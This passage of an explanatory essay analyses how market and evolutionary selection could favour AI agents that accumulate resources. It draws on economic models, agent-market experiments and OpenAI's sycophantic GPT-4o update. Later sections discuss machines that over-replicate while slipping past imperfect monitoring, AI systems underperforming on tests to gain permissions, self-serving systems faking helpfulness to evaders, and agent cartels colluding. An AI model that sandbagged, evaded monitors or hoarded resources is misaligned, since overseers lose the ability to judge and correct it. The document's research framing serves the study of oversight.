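A second market tested the effect of luck by giving two agents the same signal, so they should have finished with equal wealth. They did in two of the five runs but finished far apart in two others, and the remaining run could not be scored. The agents tended to bet everything on one outcome. If one agent bet differently from the other and lost, it had no money left to recover with. Smaller bets might have prevented this.

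Qian's markets provide evidence about accuracy but not about thrift. The agents had no way to spend their winnings and no principals to pay, so all the wealth went back into the pool each round. The agents also all ran on one company's model, and none could enter or leave the market.

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) mathematically compare learning algorithms by regret, which is how far the growth of an investor's wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have achieved in hindsight. An investor survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. So even an algorithm whose average regret per period shrinks to zero can still lose its whole share to a rival that learns a little faster.

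The winner's position can be fragile. An investor that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule does very well if the true model is among the ones it considers, but if all its models are even slightly wrong, it loses to a slower learner that assumes less about the world. Easley and colleagues also show that a change in the underlying probabilities can make a standard Bayesian learner's regret grow steadily. An AI agent that built a large share under stable conditions could lose it after such a change, however much it saved.

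All of this assumes that agents can make money, since a high retention rate does little for an agent with no earnings to retain. Grady and colleagues gave AI models a bankroll and detailed football data and had them bet through a simulated English Premier League season. Every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 per cent, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. However, the bookmakers' margin of about 5.3 per cent made the task harder, and models have improved since early 2026.

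Developers may also build selection by wealth into their systems because it improves performance. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid for the right to work on the next step of a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and rewards go to the agent whose action earns them. Every agent also pays rent. The system deletes agents whose balance falls below zero and makes modified copies of the rich ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of weak agents improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in the best run.

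Rich agents leave more copies in this system, as the selection argument requires, because the designers made that a rule. Wealth gives an agent little other power. Each agent's bid is fixed when it enters, so a rich agent cannot outbid a poor one by spending more, and the accounts are not used after training. Agents also cannot choose between saving and spending, so the experiment selects for earning but does not test thrift.

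### Incomplete markets and growing economies

Real agents rarely trade in complete markets. An agent that runs a clothing shop, for example, cannot buy a claim that pays out if a particular jacket goes out of fashion. Blume and Easley give an example in which the less accurate trader ends up richer because the market is incomplete. Two traders buy the same asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other believes it triples their money. In a complete market, the accurate trader could bet against the optimist. Here it can only buy the asset, and the optimist saves more because it expects a better return. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the accurate trader's share has fallen to 2.5 per cent.

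The result about accuracy fails in this example, but the trader that saves more still wins. Thrift does not guarantee success either. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay constructed an incomplete market, with only money and one risky asset, in which a patient trader with correct beliefs loses out.

The requirement that total resources stay bounded matters as well, because economies grow. In a growing economy a trader's survival also depends on how much it dislikes uneven consumption. Write $\gamma_i$ for the strength of this dislike, with 1 for logarithmic utility and higher numbers for a stronger dislike, and $g$ for the economy's growth rate. Blume and Easley's index, in this notation, becomes

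$$\hat{s}_i = \log\beta_i - I_\rho(\rho^i) + (1-\gamma_i)\,g$$

Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent a period and two traders have correct beliefs. The more patient one has a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\gamma$ of 3, so its index is −0.070. The other has a discount factor of 0.95 and a $\gamma$ of 1, so its index is −0.051, and it wins despite being less patient. The patient trader expects to be richer later and wants to enjoy some of that wealth now, so it saves less than its patience would suggest.

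Economists often call $\gamma$ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that the same result would occur in an economy with no risk. The result depends on how much the trader actually saves. If an AI agent's budget rules fix its retention rate, an investigator could read that rate from the accounts instead of guessing at the agent's preferences.

### Many traders and the role of luck

Populations of AI agents could be very large, so luck might matter more than skill. In 1991 Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that poorly informed traders could thrive as a group because a few would become very rich by luck. Blume and Easley reply that this requires an infinite number of traders. With any finite number, however large, the lucky streaks eventually end and the whole group's share disappears. That may take a long time, though, and a large population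 of agents could contain lucky winners for as long as anyone observes it.

The draft *Market Selection in Large Economies* (Massari, 2014) models a market with infinitely many traders. One group learns from experience. In the other, each trader holds a fixed belief about the odds, and together they cover every possible belief. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the fixed-belief group takes over, because its members each think prices are wrong and save heavily to profit from the mistake, and someone among them always turns out to be nearly right. Nobody can tell in advance which of them will end up rich. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the learners win.

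Having an agent imitate whichever trader is currently the richest can fail to avoid the problem, as Massari (2017) shows in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*. Suppose two equally accurate traders keep overtaking each other. The imitator switches only after a new leader has pulled ahead, so it loses a little at every change, even if switching is free. These losses add up until it has nothing left. An agent that stuck with either trader would have done better.

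### Payouts and taxes

An agent stops growing if its principal withdraws all the profit, but much smaller withdrawals can make it grow more slowly than a rival. In the example of 5 per cent growth against 3 per cent, a principal who withdrew 2 per cent of the faster agent's holdings each period would cut its growth to 2.9 per cent, just below its rival's.

Selection can also act on owners' habits. An agent whose owner reinvests its profits will have more resources after a few years than one whose owner spends them, even if both run on the same model. Differences in thrift between agents may therefore simply reflect how patient their owners are.

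Taxes can slow the shift, but a flat tax will not stop it. If the government took 40 per cent of all profits, growth of 5 and 3 per cent would fall to 3 and 1.8 per cent, and the fully reinvesting type would need about 392 periods to reach half of all wealth instead of 239. A flat annual tax on wealth would not change the timing, because it takes the same fraction from both types. To stop the shift, a tax would have to fall more heavily on agents that retain more. A tax on dividends alone falls more heavily on agents that retain less, which gives owners a reason to leave profits invested.

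Payouts reduce a single agent's share more reliably than the combined share of all AI agents. If a principal spends the money on a holiday, no agent directs it unless the hotel's owner hands it to one. If the principal gives it to a different agent to invest, AI agents together direct as much as before. How much money AI agents direct compared with people therefore depends partly on what people do with the payouts. The proposal to tax A-corps and share out the proceeds would help people keep up only if they saved some of the money and kept control of it.

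People who expect AI to replace human labour might save much more than they do now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households with this expectation, where each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the replacement happens. The households compete to save, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent when wealth doesn't affect who controls the AI labour. Since every household does the same, none gets ahead, and all consume less in the meantime. The model concerns human owners, but owners with these expectations would also have a reason to leave profits with their agents if they thought the money would grow fastest there.

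## How buyers and developers choose which agents are copied

Many decisions change the mix of agents in use. An owner may leave profits with an agent, developers release and retire models, companies renew or cancel the agents they run, users switch assistants, and agents hire other agents. Premise 3 of the selection argument, that agents which gather more resources stay in use longer or leave more copies, is true only if these decisions favour accumulation, intentionally or not.

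### Who chooses, and what they see

Developers pay to train and run a model, and they see more of it before release than anyone else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reviewers consider scores on test questions, safety test results, in-house experts' impressions, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a small trial with users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o did well with those users, although some experts felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it, found that it flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and began withdrawing it within days. The company had trained the update partly on users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, and none of its pre-release tests tracked flattery.

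Developers also reject models because of how they behave. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's bar for safety. Developers may also retire a model because few people use it. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The company had already brought the model back once, after some paying subscribers said they preferred its warmth. It used their comments in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so a trait that users liked passed to later models even though GPT-4o was retired.

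A company that uses an agent may pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. It knows what the agent costs and, if it checks, how good the work is. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74 per cent of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reports that 89 per cent of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. That figure comes from Cloudera, a software vendor, but Palazzolo, in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting*, also describes large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers.

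Companies may still be slow to replace an agent that works. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found older versions of openly available models in use alongside newer ones. A plausible reason is that companies have already tested the older version and adjusted their prompts to it, and would have to repeat that work for a replacement. A snapshot of demand cannot confirm this, but if it is right, an agent can stay in use because it was adopted early.

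Individual users judge mostly by the answers they get, and they can switch easily. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 per cent of 170 active users of chat assistants used two or more. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Use of a better model jumped on its release and levelled off within a few weeks. Some releases drew users away from older models, while others had no obvious effect on demand for other models. As with Lewontin's bacteria in plentiful broth, a model can gain share without taking customers from another.

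An agent that hires another agent spends its principal's money, sometimes knowing very little about the agent it hires. In *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eleven models could hand parts of their tasks to one another. Given only a list of names, the models picked the peer with the best record in the relevant skill 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for a random choice. Letting them look up each peer's test results raised this to 29.5 per cent. They also chose models from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict, which would help an already common family of models spread further. The quality of the finished work hardly changed with the information available, so a principal who looked only at results would have had no reason to correct these choices.

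Agents that shop for people can put speed ahead of quality. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), they tended to accept the first adequate offer, which gave the first business to reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The simulated platform in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* chose workers by price and public reputation because nobody could observe their skill. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the work by bidding an average of 55 per cent of the posted budget. Agents also spent more time training when paid for the quality of their work than when paid a flat fee.

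Buyers and developers choose agents by price, speed, reputation, results or personal preference. If their choices favour agents that accumulate resources, it is because accumulation correlates with the qualities they are choosing for.

### Twenty agents in a simulated market

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues tested whether selection can change a trait that nobody pays for. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was asked to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

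In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors, whose prompt Claude rewrote to make a new agent. Nobody told the agents how the market paid or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude did not know the payment rule either. Any change in the population therefore came from which prompts were copied and how they were rewritten, not from the agents' planning.

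The pressure was strong in both markets. To break even, an agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80 per cent of the time, since a one-in-five chance of a 500-unit fine cancels the 100-unit fee, while one in the token market had to write no more than 100 tokens. At the start, the average agent in either market was losing a little over 200 units a round, enough to use up its balance within five rounds.

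Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, with these average results:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
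| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The successful prompts in the accuracy market contained instructions to work step by step and check the result. Those in the token market forbade explanation, and one included the line "Silence is mandatory".

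The neutral condition shows the effect of rewriting without selection, which corresponds to the second term of the Price equation. Accuracy and token use both rose in this condition, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate, although with only ten runs the rises could be due to chance. By the last round, agents in the accuracy market were significantly more accurate than the neutral ones but did not use significantly more tokens. Selection therefore explains some of the gain in accuracy but may not explain the longer answers. The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, where accuracy and token use both fell although they rose in the neutral condition.

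Accuracy fell sharply in the token market, although nobody had penalised it. Across the experiment's 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it. Language models do long calculations better when they write out the steps, so a prompt that saves tokens by forbidding the steps makes mistakes more likely.

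In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. None of the neutral runs ended with one lineage, even though they replaced agents at the same rate, so fast turnover alone does not explain this. When one founder's descendants take over, an incidental habit in its prompt can spread with them even if it doesn't save tokens.

The experiment did not measure accumulation. Agents could not spend their money, reinvest it or ask for a bigger budget, so selection could not act on how much they kept. They also could not communicate, which left open whether competition encourages deception. The cheap agents got nine out of ten answers wrong, so a buyer who checked a handful of answers would have cancelled.

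The token market therefore resembles real purchasing only where buyers cannot or do not check the work. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that failing agents are less likely to spread where buyers verify results, but point out that in some fields nobody verifies them. They used only one model and did not try a market that charged for both errors and tokens. Such a market would be closer to the position of a company with a large token bill and demanding customers.

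### Lande and Arnold's equation

Biologists have a standard way to calculate side effects of this kind. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for measuring selection on several traits at once. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, gives the central result as

$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

$\Delta\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ lists the change in the average of each trait from one generation to the next. $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ lists each trait's direct effect on relative fitness, with the other traits held constant. $\mathbf{G}$ is a table that records how much each trait varies in ways that offspring inherit, and how far those inherited differences go together from one trait to another. For two traits, the equation becomes

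$$\Delta\bar{z}_1 = G_{11}\beta_1 + G_{12}\beta_2, \qquad \Delta\bar{z}_2 = G_{21}\beta_1 + G_{22}\beta_2$$

The term $G_{21}\beta_1$ is the change in trait 2 that results from selection on trait 1. It can be large even if trait 2 has no effect of its own on fitness ($\beta_2 = 0$). In the token market, selection reduced token use (trait 1), and agents earned nothing for accuracy (trait 2). Accuracy fell as well because $G_{21}$ was positive.

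If copies are exact, the equation gives the same total change as the selection term of the Price equation. It also separates the direct effect from the side effect, which matters when inferring from records what selection favours. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 pentatomid bugs, 39 of them alive, on the shore of Lake Michigan. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes on average, but a large thorax improved a bug's chance of survival when the other measurements were held constant. Bugs with large thoraxes tended to have long wings, and long wings sharply reduced survival.

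A company's records could mislead in the same way. They might show that the agents it renewed gathered more resources than the ones it cancelled, even though its managers chose only by profit.

Selection on one trait can change a second trait as much as direct selection on the second trait does. Holsinger calculates from Arnold's data on Californian garter snakes that 49 per cent of the difference in the number of tail vertebrae between inland and coastal populations came from selection on the number of body vertebrae. The calculation assumes that selection caused the whole difference and that $\mathbf{G}$ stayed constant.

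### When choosing for profit raises accumulation

Suppose that buyers keep and copy agents according to profit, and that the copies are exact. The table below applies the equation to profit and accumulation, both in standard deviations, using invented numbers. In this example, an agent whose profit is one standard deviation higher has a relative fitness 0.4 higher.

| Correlation between profit and accumulation | Direct effect of accumulation on fitness | Change in profit | Change in accumulation |
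|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |

In the first row, accumulation rises by half as much as profit even though buyers are indifferent to it. In the last row, buyers also rate agents lower for accumulating. This can stop accumulation from rising, but it leaves buyers with less profitable agents than they could have had.

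Copying profitable agents favors resource accumulation only if those agents tend to accumulate resources. There are good reasons to think they do, since an agent that reinvests its earnings has more money to earn with, and one with wider permissions can finish jobs that another has to hand back. But the owner does not receive the money an agent keeps, so whether accumulating agents appear more profitable may depend on when the owner measures profit.

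Suppose two agents have equal holdings and each earns 10 per cent a month on them. The first retains 80 per cent of its earnings and the second retains 20 per cent, paying the rest to their owner. In the first month, the first agent pays out only a quarter as much as the second. But its holdings grow by 8 per cent a month rather than 2 per cent, so after about two years it pays out more. An owner who compares early monthly payouts and cancels the agent that pays less would select against accumulation, while one who waits long enough would select for it.

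Owners can also weaken the connection between profit and accumulation. A buyer can do little about the link between token use and accuracy, which comes from how language models compute, but a retention rate may be set only by a budget policy. If a company requires every agent to hand over its surplus at the end of the month, profitable agents will keep no more than unprofitable ones, and choosing for profit will not favour high retention. Separating profit from accumulation would be harder if the same habit produced both, such as a readiness to ask for more authority whenever a task stalls.

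A correlation between traits may only delay buyers who want agents that are profitable and hand over what they earn. In *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, Svensson (2023) explains that when traits are correlated, a population takes a slower, curved path towards the best combination but may still reach it. Svensson also stresses that biologists can measure selection on a trait without knowing how offspring inherit it. By the same method, a researcher with a company's records of renewals, profits and budgets could estimate the direct effect of accumulation on an agent's survival without knowing how developers copy their models.

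Some buyers and developers judge agents directly by their holdings. For example, some tests of business skill rank agents by how much money they have at the end. Choosing agents this way selects for accumulation itself as well as for competence.

### Copying the richest agents

Economy of Minds, the system in which agents bid for the right to work on a problem, is designed to use wealth this way. All its agents run on the same unchanging model. Qi and colleagues gave each agent a prompt that determines when it offers to act, another that determines what it does, and a fixed bid, and selection acts on these. An agent earns only from rewards and from the next agent's bid, so its wealth mainly measures its usefulness.

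Performance improved as the population changed. On questions about company filings, its score rose from 45 to 60 per cent over 30 training tasks, while a single agent with access to every tool scored 45. On a chip-design task measured by energy used multiplied by time taken, where lower is better, the population reached 39.3, against 43.1 for a single agent using the same model. The population averaged only 8.5 per cent on scientific research questions, but a rival self-improving system scored 1.8.

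John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the best run in mathematics reached 57 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent using the same model. The average run reached only 43.9 per cent, so the best run overstates typical performance.

The system copies rich agents, but it also makes some new agents by correcting the prompts of failed ones, so poor agents leave descendants too. On the financial questions, correcting failed agents mattered at least as much as copying rich ones. The full system averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent without copies of rich agents and 26.0 per cent without corrected versions of failed ones.

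In at least one market, selection by wealth did not favour the agent with the widest access. Qi and colleagues took a population of specialists with one tool each and added a generalist that could use every tool. The generalist multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's prompt had filled up with broad instructions, while the specialists had developed sharper rules for narrow jobs.

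Rich agents also compete with their own copies. Each new agent slightly outbids its competitors at the first step where it can act, so it wins its first auction and may take over work its parent used to do. Bids rise until a new agent can make little profit.

Groups of agents could escape some of this pressure by colluding. Qi and colleagues show mathematically that, because payments between members cancel out, a cartel can survive, and might even become a monopoly, as long as it does not lose money overall in its dealings with outsiders. Selection would then act on the cartel's wealth instead of each agent's.

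So far, people have written the rules of this economy, much as breeders decide which animals to mate. The populations have contained only 10 to 17 agents. Chloe Huangyuan Su, one of the researchers, told John about a possible next step in which agents work out which rules help or hinder them and propose new ones. Those agents would then influence the criteria for which of them the system copies.

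## Markets in which buyers cannot see what a machine favours

Buyers can select against accumulation only if they can recognise it before they pay. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a competitive economy in which software divides a machine's output between people and building more machines. They found that the market can protect people if buyers know exactly what the software will do, but that if buyers know this only approximately, the only stable outcome leaves people nothing to consume.

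### An economy of machines that make machines

The economy uses hardware $H$ and electricity $E$ to produce output $F(H,E)$. Each unit of output can be consumed or turned into new hardware. Production uses up the hardware each period, so people can consume only what remains after replacing it, $F(H,E)-H$. The supply of electricity is fixed. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, so Ely and Szentes can treat each unit of hardware as a separate firm. A firm that uses $e$ units of electricity produces $f(e)$.

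A machine is a unit of hardware and its software, which is described by a single number, $h$. The machine turns its first $h$ units of output into new machines, each with a copy of the same software, and the rest into consumption goods. A machine with $h=1$ therefore replaces itself exactly, while one with $h=1.2$ leaves 1.2 successors if it has enough electricity. The firm chooses how much electricity to supply and can leave the machine unplugged. Ely and Szentes regard this control as a best case for humans.

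For example, let $F(H,E)=4HE/(H+E)$ and let there be 1,000 units of electricity. People do best with 1,000 machines, which produce 2,000 units of output. Of these, 1,000 replace the machines and 1,000 go to consumption. With 3,000 machines, output rises to 3,000, but replacing the machines takes all of it.

In the model, people own the firms and the electricity and receive all the profits. The machines own nothing, and none steals, deceives or disobeys. Each divides its output as its software directs. The model therefore concerns the combined share of resources that goes to machines, and no single machine becomes powerful.

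Firms take prices as given and maximise profit. In a Walrasian equilibrium, every firm and consumer makes its best choice at the current prices, and supply equals demand in every market. In the example's efficient equilibrium, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumption goods can each cost 1. A firm spends 2 on a machine and its electricity, then sells one new machine and one unit of consumption goods for a total of 2, so it breaks even.

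### Prices when buyers can read the software

Suppose a copying error gives a few machines a higher $h$. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if altered machines that are too few to affect prices cannot multiply faster than the existing ones.

Under perfect transparency, machines with different software trade at different prices. Suppose machines with $h$ above 1 sell for nothing, and a firm has one with an $h$ of 1.2. If the firm supplies a unit of electricity, it gets 1.2 worthless machines and 0.8 units of consumption goods, which do not cover the electricity bill of 1. Supplying less electricity does not help, because the machine makes its worthless copies first. The firm does best to leave the machine unplugged, so the machine has no successors. Ely and Szentes's Theorem 1 states that stable equilibria of this kind exist, and people's consumption in them is as high as it can be.

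The theorem allows for unstable equilibria even under perfect transparency. If all machines sold for 1, a firm could sell the same machine's output for 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and break even as before. It would have no reason to unplug the machine, whose descendants would grow in number by 20 per cent a generation. Stability therefore requires buyers both to recognise self-promoting machines and to pay less for them.

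At the opposite extreme, buyers know nothing about the software, so all machines sell at one price and receive the same amount of electricity. Any machine with $h$ above 1 then spreads, and the efficient equilibrium is unstable.

### Why slightly blurred information reverses the result

Between these extremes, buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, off by at most $a$ in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading lies between $1-a$ and $1+a$. In equilibrium, buyers expect every machine to be ordinary and attribute any reading in that range to error. Only a reading above $1+a$ reveals that a machine makes too many copies.

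Ely and Szentes assume the worst for such a machine, namely that buyers destroy all its offspring whenever its reading is too high. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the error is below $x$, and $g(x)$ its density. The machine's growth per generation is then at least

$$h\,G(1+a-h)$$

which is the number of copies multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. The derivative with respect to $h$, their Equation 9, is

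$$G(1+a-h)-h\,g(1+a-h)$$

The first term is the benefit of making slightly more copies, and the second is the loss from the added risk of detection. At $h=1$ the benefit is 1, and the loss is zero because errors close to the maximum are extremely rare. So a machine that makes very slightly more than one copy always spreads.

The table below shows the two effects when no error exceeds 0.1 and the density falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1.

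| Copies per machine | Reproductive advantage | Chance of detection | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.00495 |
| 1.001 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1.0001 | 0.01% | 0.00005% | 1.0001 |

Reducing a machine's deviation to a tenth cuts its reproductive advantage to a tenth, but cuts the chance of detection to a hundredth. Buyers eliminate machines that make 5 per cent too many copies but miss those that make 1 per cent too many. If the readings were ten times as accurate, buyers would eliminate machines that make more than about 0.02 per cent too many, but smaller deviations would still spread.

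The surplus machines compete for a fixed supply of electricity. The example's stable outcome has 3,000 machines with a third of a unit each, just enough for each one to replace itself. A machine that set aside some output for people would leave less than one successor, and its line would die out. A machine with a higher $h$ has no spare output to turn into more copies. Electricity is free at this point, but no firm gains by using more, because the extra output would only be more worthless machines. This is the only kind of stable equilibrium under imperfect transparency (Ely and Szentes, Theorem 3).

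In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) call the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, under which competitive markets lead to efficient outcomes. In their setting, owners keep control throughout, whereas Chassang (2026) removes human control in *Interactive Alignment* and asks whether agents could police one another.

The claim that any imperfection is enough depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes's proof requires a continuous density, which falls to zero at the largest possible error. If instead every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect a machine that made 1 per cent too many copies 5 per cent of the time. If they destroyed its offspring whenever they detected it, its growth factor would be about 0.96, and the efficient equilibrium could survive. The assumption of a continuous density is still reasonable, because measurement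 errors usually become gradually rarer as they get larger.

The result also holds only if deviations can be very small. If software could make only one copy or two, even fairly crude monitoring would catch the software that made two. An AI agent's budget policy can differ by a fraction of a per cent, but a permission is often either granted or refused.

### How well the assumptions fit AI in 2026

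The model's assumption that machines make machines is its furthest from current practice, although the gap is narrowing. Ely and Szentes mention robots that build robots, but also mean the model to cover AI that helps to train AI. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the new code at Anthropic, its developer. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that AI is roughly doubling the pace of Anthropic's work. But Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without human help. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, reaches the same conclusion, reporting that AI writes over 75 per cent of Google's production code but that only 11.9 per cent of pull requests (proposed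 code changes) involve little human interaction.

Writing the code for a new AI model is also different from deciding how many resources to spend on it. In Ely and Szentes's model the software decides how much to spend, while at AI companies people still set the computing budgets. The closest present equivalent may be an agent that manages a company's software spending and slightly overestimates how much AI the company needs. If the company accepts its recommendations, it buys more AI with some of the money that could have gone to customers or shareholders.

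The assumption that machines inherit a bias holds exactly for copied weights and prompts. It is less reliable when a developer trains a new model, since small changes in training can change behaviour unexpectedly. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to suggest hiring an assassin to solve a marital problem. A slight preference for expansion might disappear in the next model, or become so large that buyers notice it.

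The model includes no regulator, which is still mostly realistic. Way Into AI reports that California has proposed a shutdown power, but it does not yet restrain anyone. In a later version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh point out that agents have no equivalent of the registers that identify people and companies. Regulators also lack the inside access they need to understand the most advanced AI models.

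In the model, there is also nobody who traces a faulty machine's relatives and recalls them. This assumption fails for AI models that run on their developer's computers. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled every copy in ChatGPT. The assumption holds better for AI models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall copies from other people's computers.

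Ely and Szentes also assume that disposing of surplus machines has some cost, however small. They say that free disposal would complicate the analysis without changing the result qualitatively. But it would make the decline more gradual. In the example economy with free disposal, consumption would be 99 per cent of its maximum when every machine made 1.01 copies and 34 per cent when every machine made two.

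Time may be the most important assumption, because evolutionary stability concerns where a population ends up, not how fast it gets there. The best invader in the table grows by about 0.5 per cent a generation. Starting from one machine in a million, it would need about 2,800 generations to reach half the population. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines a generation of AI as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, so 2,800 generations would take at least 700 years. If people copied prompts or agent set-ups every day, they would take less than eight years.

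Poor monitoring also lets an invading machine spread sooner. If buyers could detect nothing, a machine that made 1.1 copies would reach half the population in about 145 generations. If the readings in the table were ten times as accurate, the fastest invader would take about a hundred times as long, roughly 280,000 generations. Better information would therefore be valuable, even though in the model it only delays the outcome.

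Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on an earlier draft, suggests other changes to the model, such as dropping constant returns to scale so that rising costs make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The fixed supply of electricity already limits the total number of machines, so rising costs would help people only if they affected self-promoting machines more than ordinary ones. The post also proposes better contracts between people and machines. These might work for an AI agent that responds to rewards, but the machines in this model follow a fixed rule, so no reward could change what they do.

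### What audits and interpretability could change

Audits could restore the penalty if auditors were willing to reject some good machines. Ely and Szentes do not analyse such a rule, but their growth formula can be applied to it. In the table, buyers destroy a machine's offspring only when its reading is above 1.10, which no ordinary machine can produce. If a regulator lowered the limit to 1.095, machines that make about 1.005 copies would do best, and those that make noticeably more or fewer would become a smaller share of the population. The regulator would scrap about one new machine in 200, and the population would stop drifting towards expansion.

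Individual buyers would have no reason to apply this limit themselves. Almost every machine with a reading between 1.095 and 1.10 is ordinary and works as well as any other. If some buyers refused these machines, others would profit by buying them at a discount until the price returned to normal. The benefit of rejecting them goes to all consumers in later generations, so somebody has to enforce the limit on the whole market.

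AI developers could also pool information about a model in a way that its buyers cannot. Thousands of copies of one model carry the same version name, and averaging 10,000 independent readings cuts the typical error a hundredfold. A register of agents like the one Hadfield and Koh call for would make this averaging easier. Averaging would work less well for habits that come from a company's own prompts or budget rules, because two agents with the same version name may have different set-ups.

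Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, might reveal a preference for expansion before deployment. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, describe better interpretability as a narrower range of beliefs about a system's bias. In their model, it is more valuable when the average bias is also lower. They study one designer setting permissions, not a reproducing population, so they do not show that interpretability would stop the drift. In Ely and Szentes's terms, interpretability would make the readings more accurate.

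Tests may reveal less if an AI system can deliberately underperform. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable system can pass for a weaker one, but not the reverse. If the more capable systems are also less biased, a developer can use test results to set permissions and do as well as if it knew each system's abilities and biases. If the more capable systems are more biased, the developer can do no better than to give every system the same permissions. The second case would apply if accumulation tended to accompany competence. A system that underperformed to gain wider permissions would not be rule-abiding, but buyers trying to tell the two kinds apart would face the same difficulty.

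A harsh penalty can also favour self-serving systems. Lo and Zhao consider AI systems that help people but reproduce less as a result, and others that keep everything for themselves. In one example, helping reduces a system's offspring by 10 per cent, and evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of systems. The evaluators cut the offspring of any system they judge to be self-serving. Helpful systems do best only if this penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, openly self-serving systems do better. Above it, the most successful systems are self-serving ones that give up 15 per cent of their offspring to look helpful, because they avoid the penalties that evaluators mistakenly impose on helpful systems.

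Even without deliberate penalties, evaluators may have to be quite accurate. In another part of Lo and Zhao's model, people restoring AI after a failure that affects many copies at once favour helpful systems. Suppose such failures occur in 2 per cent of generations, helping again puts a system at a 10 per cent disadvantage, and AI cannot recover without people. Under Lo and Zhao's formula, selection favours some helpfulness only if people direct their support correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time. This result is less severe than Ely and Szentes's because evaluators need not be perfect. The disadvantage from helping is fixed in Lo and Zhao's model, so a system cannot evade detection by helping only slightly less than the others.

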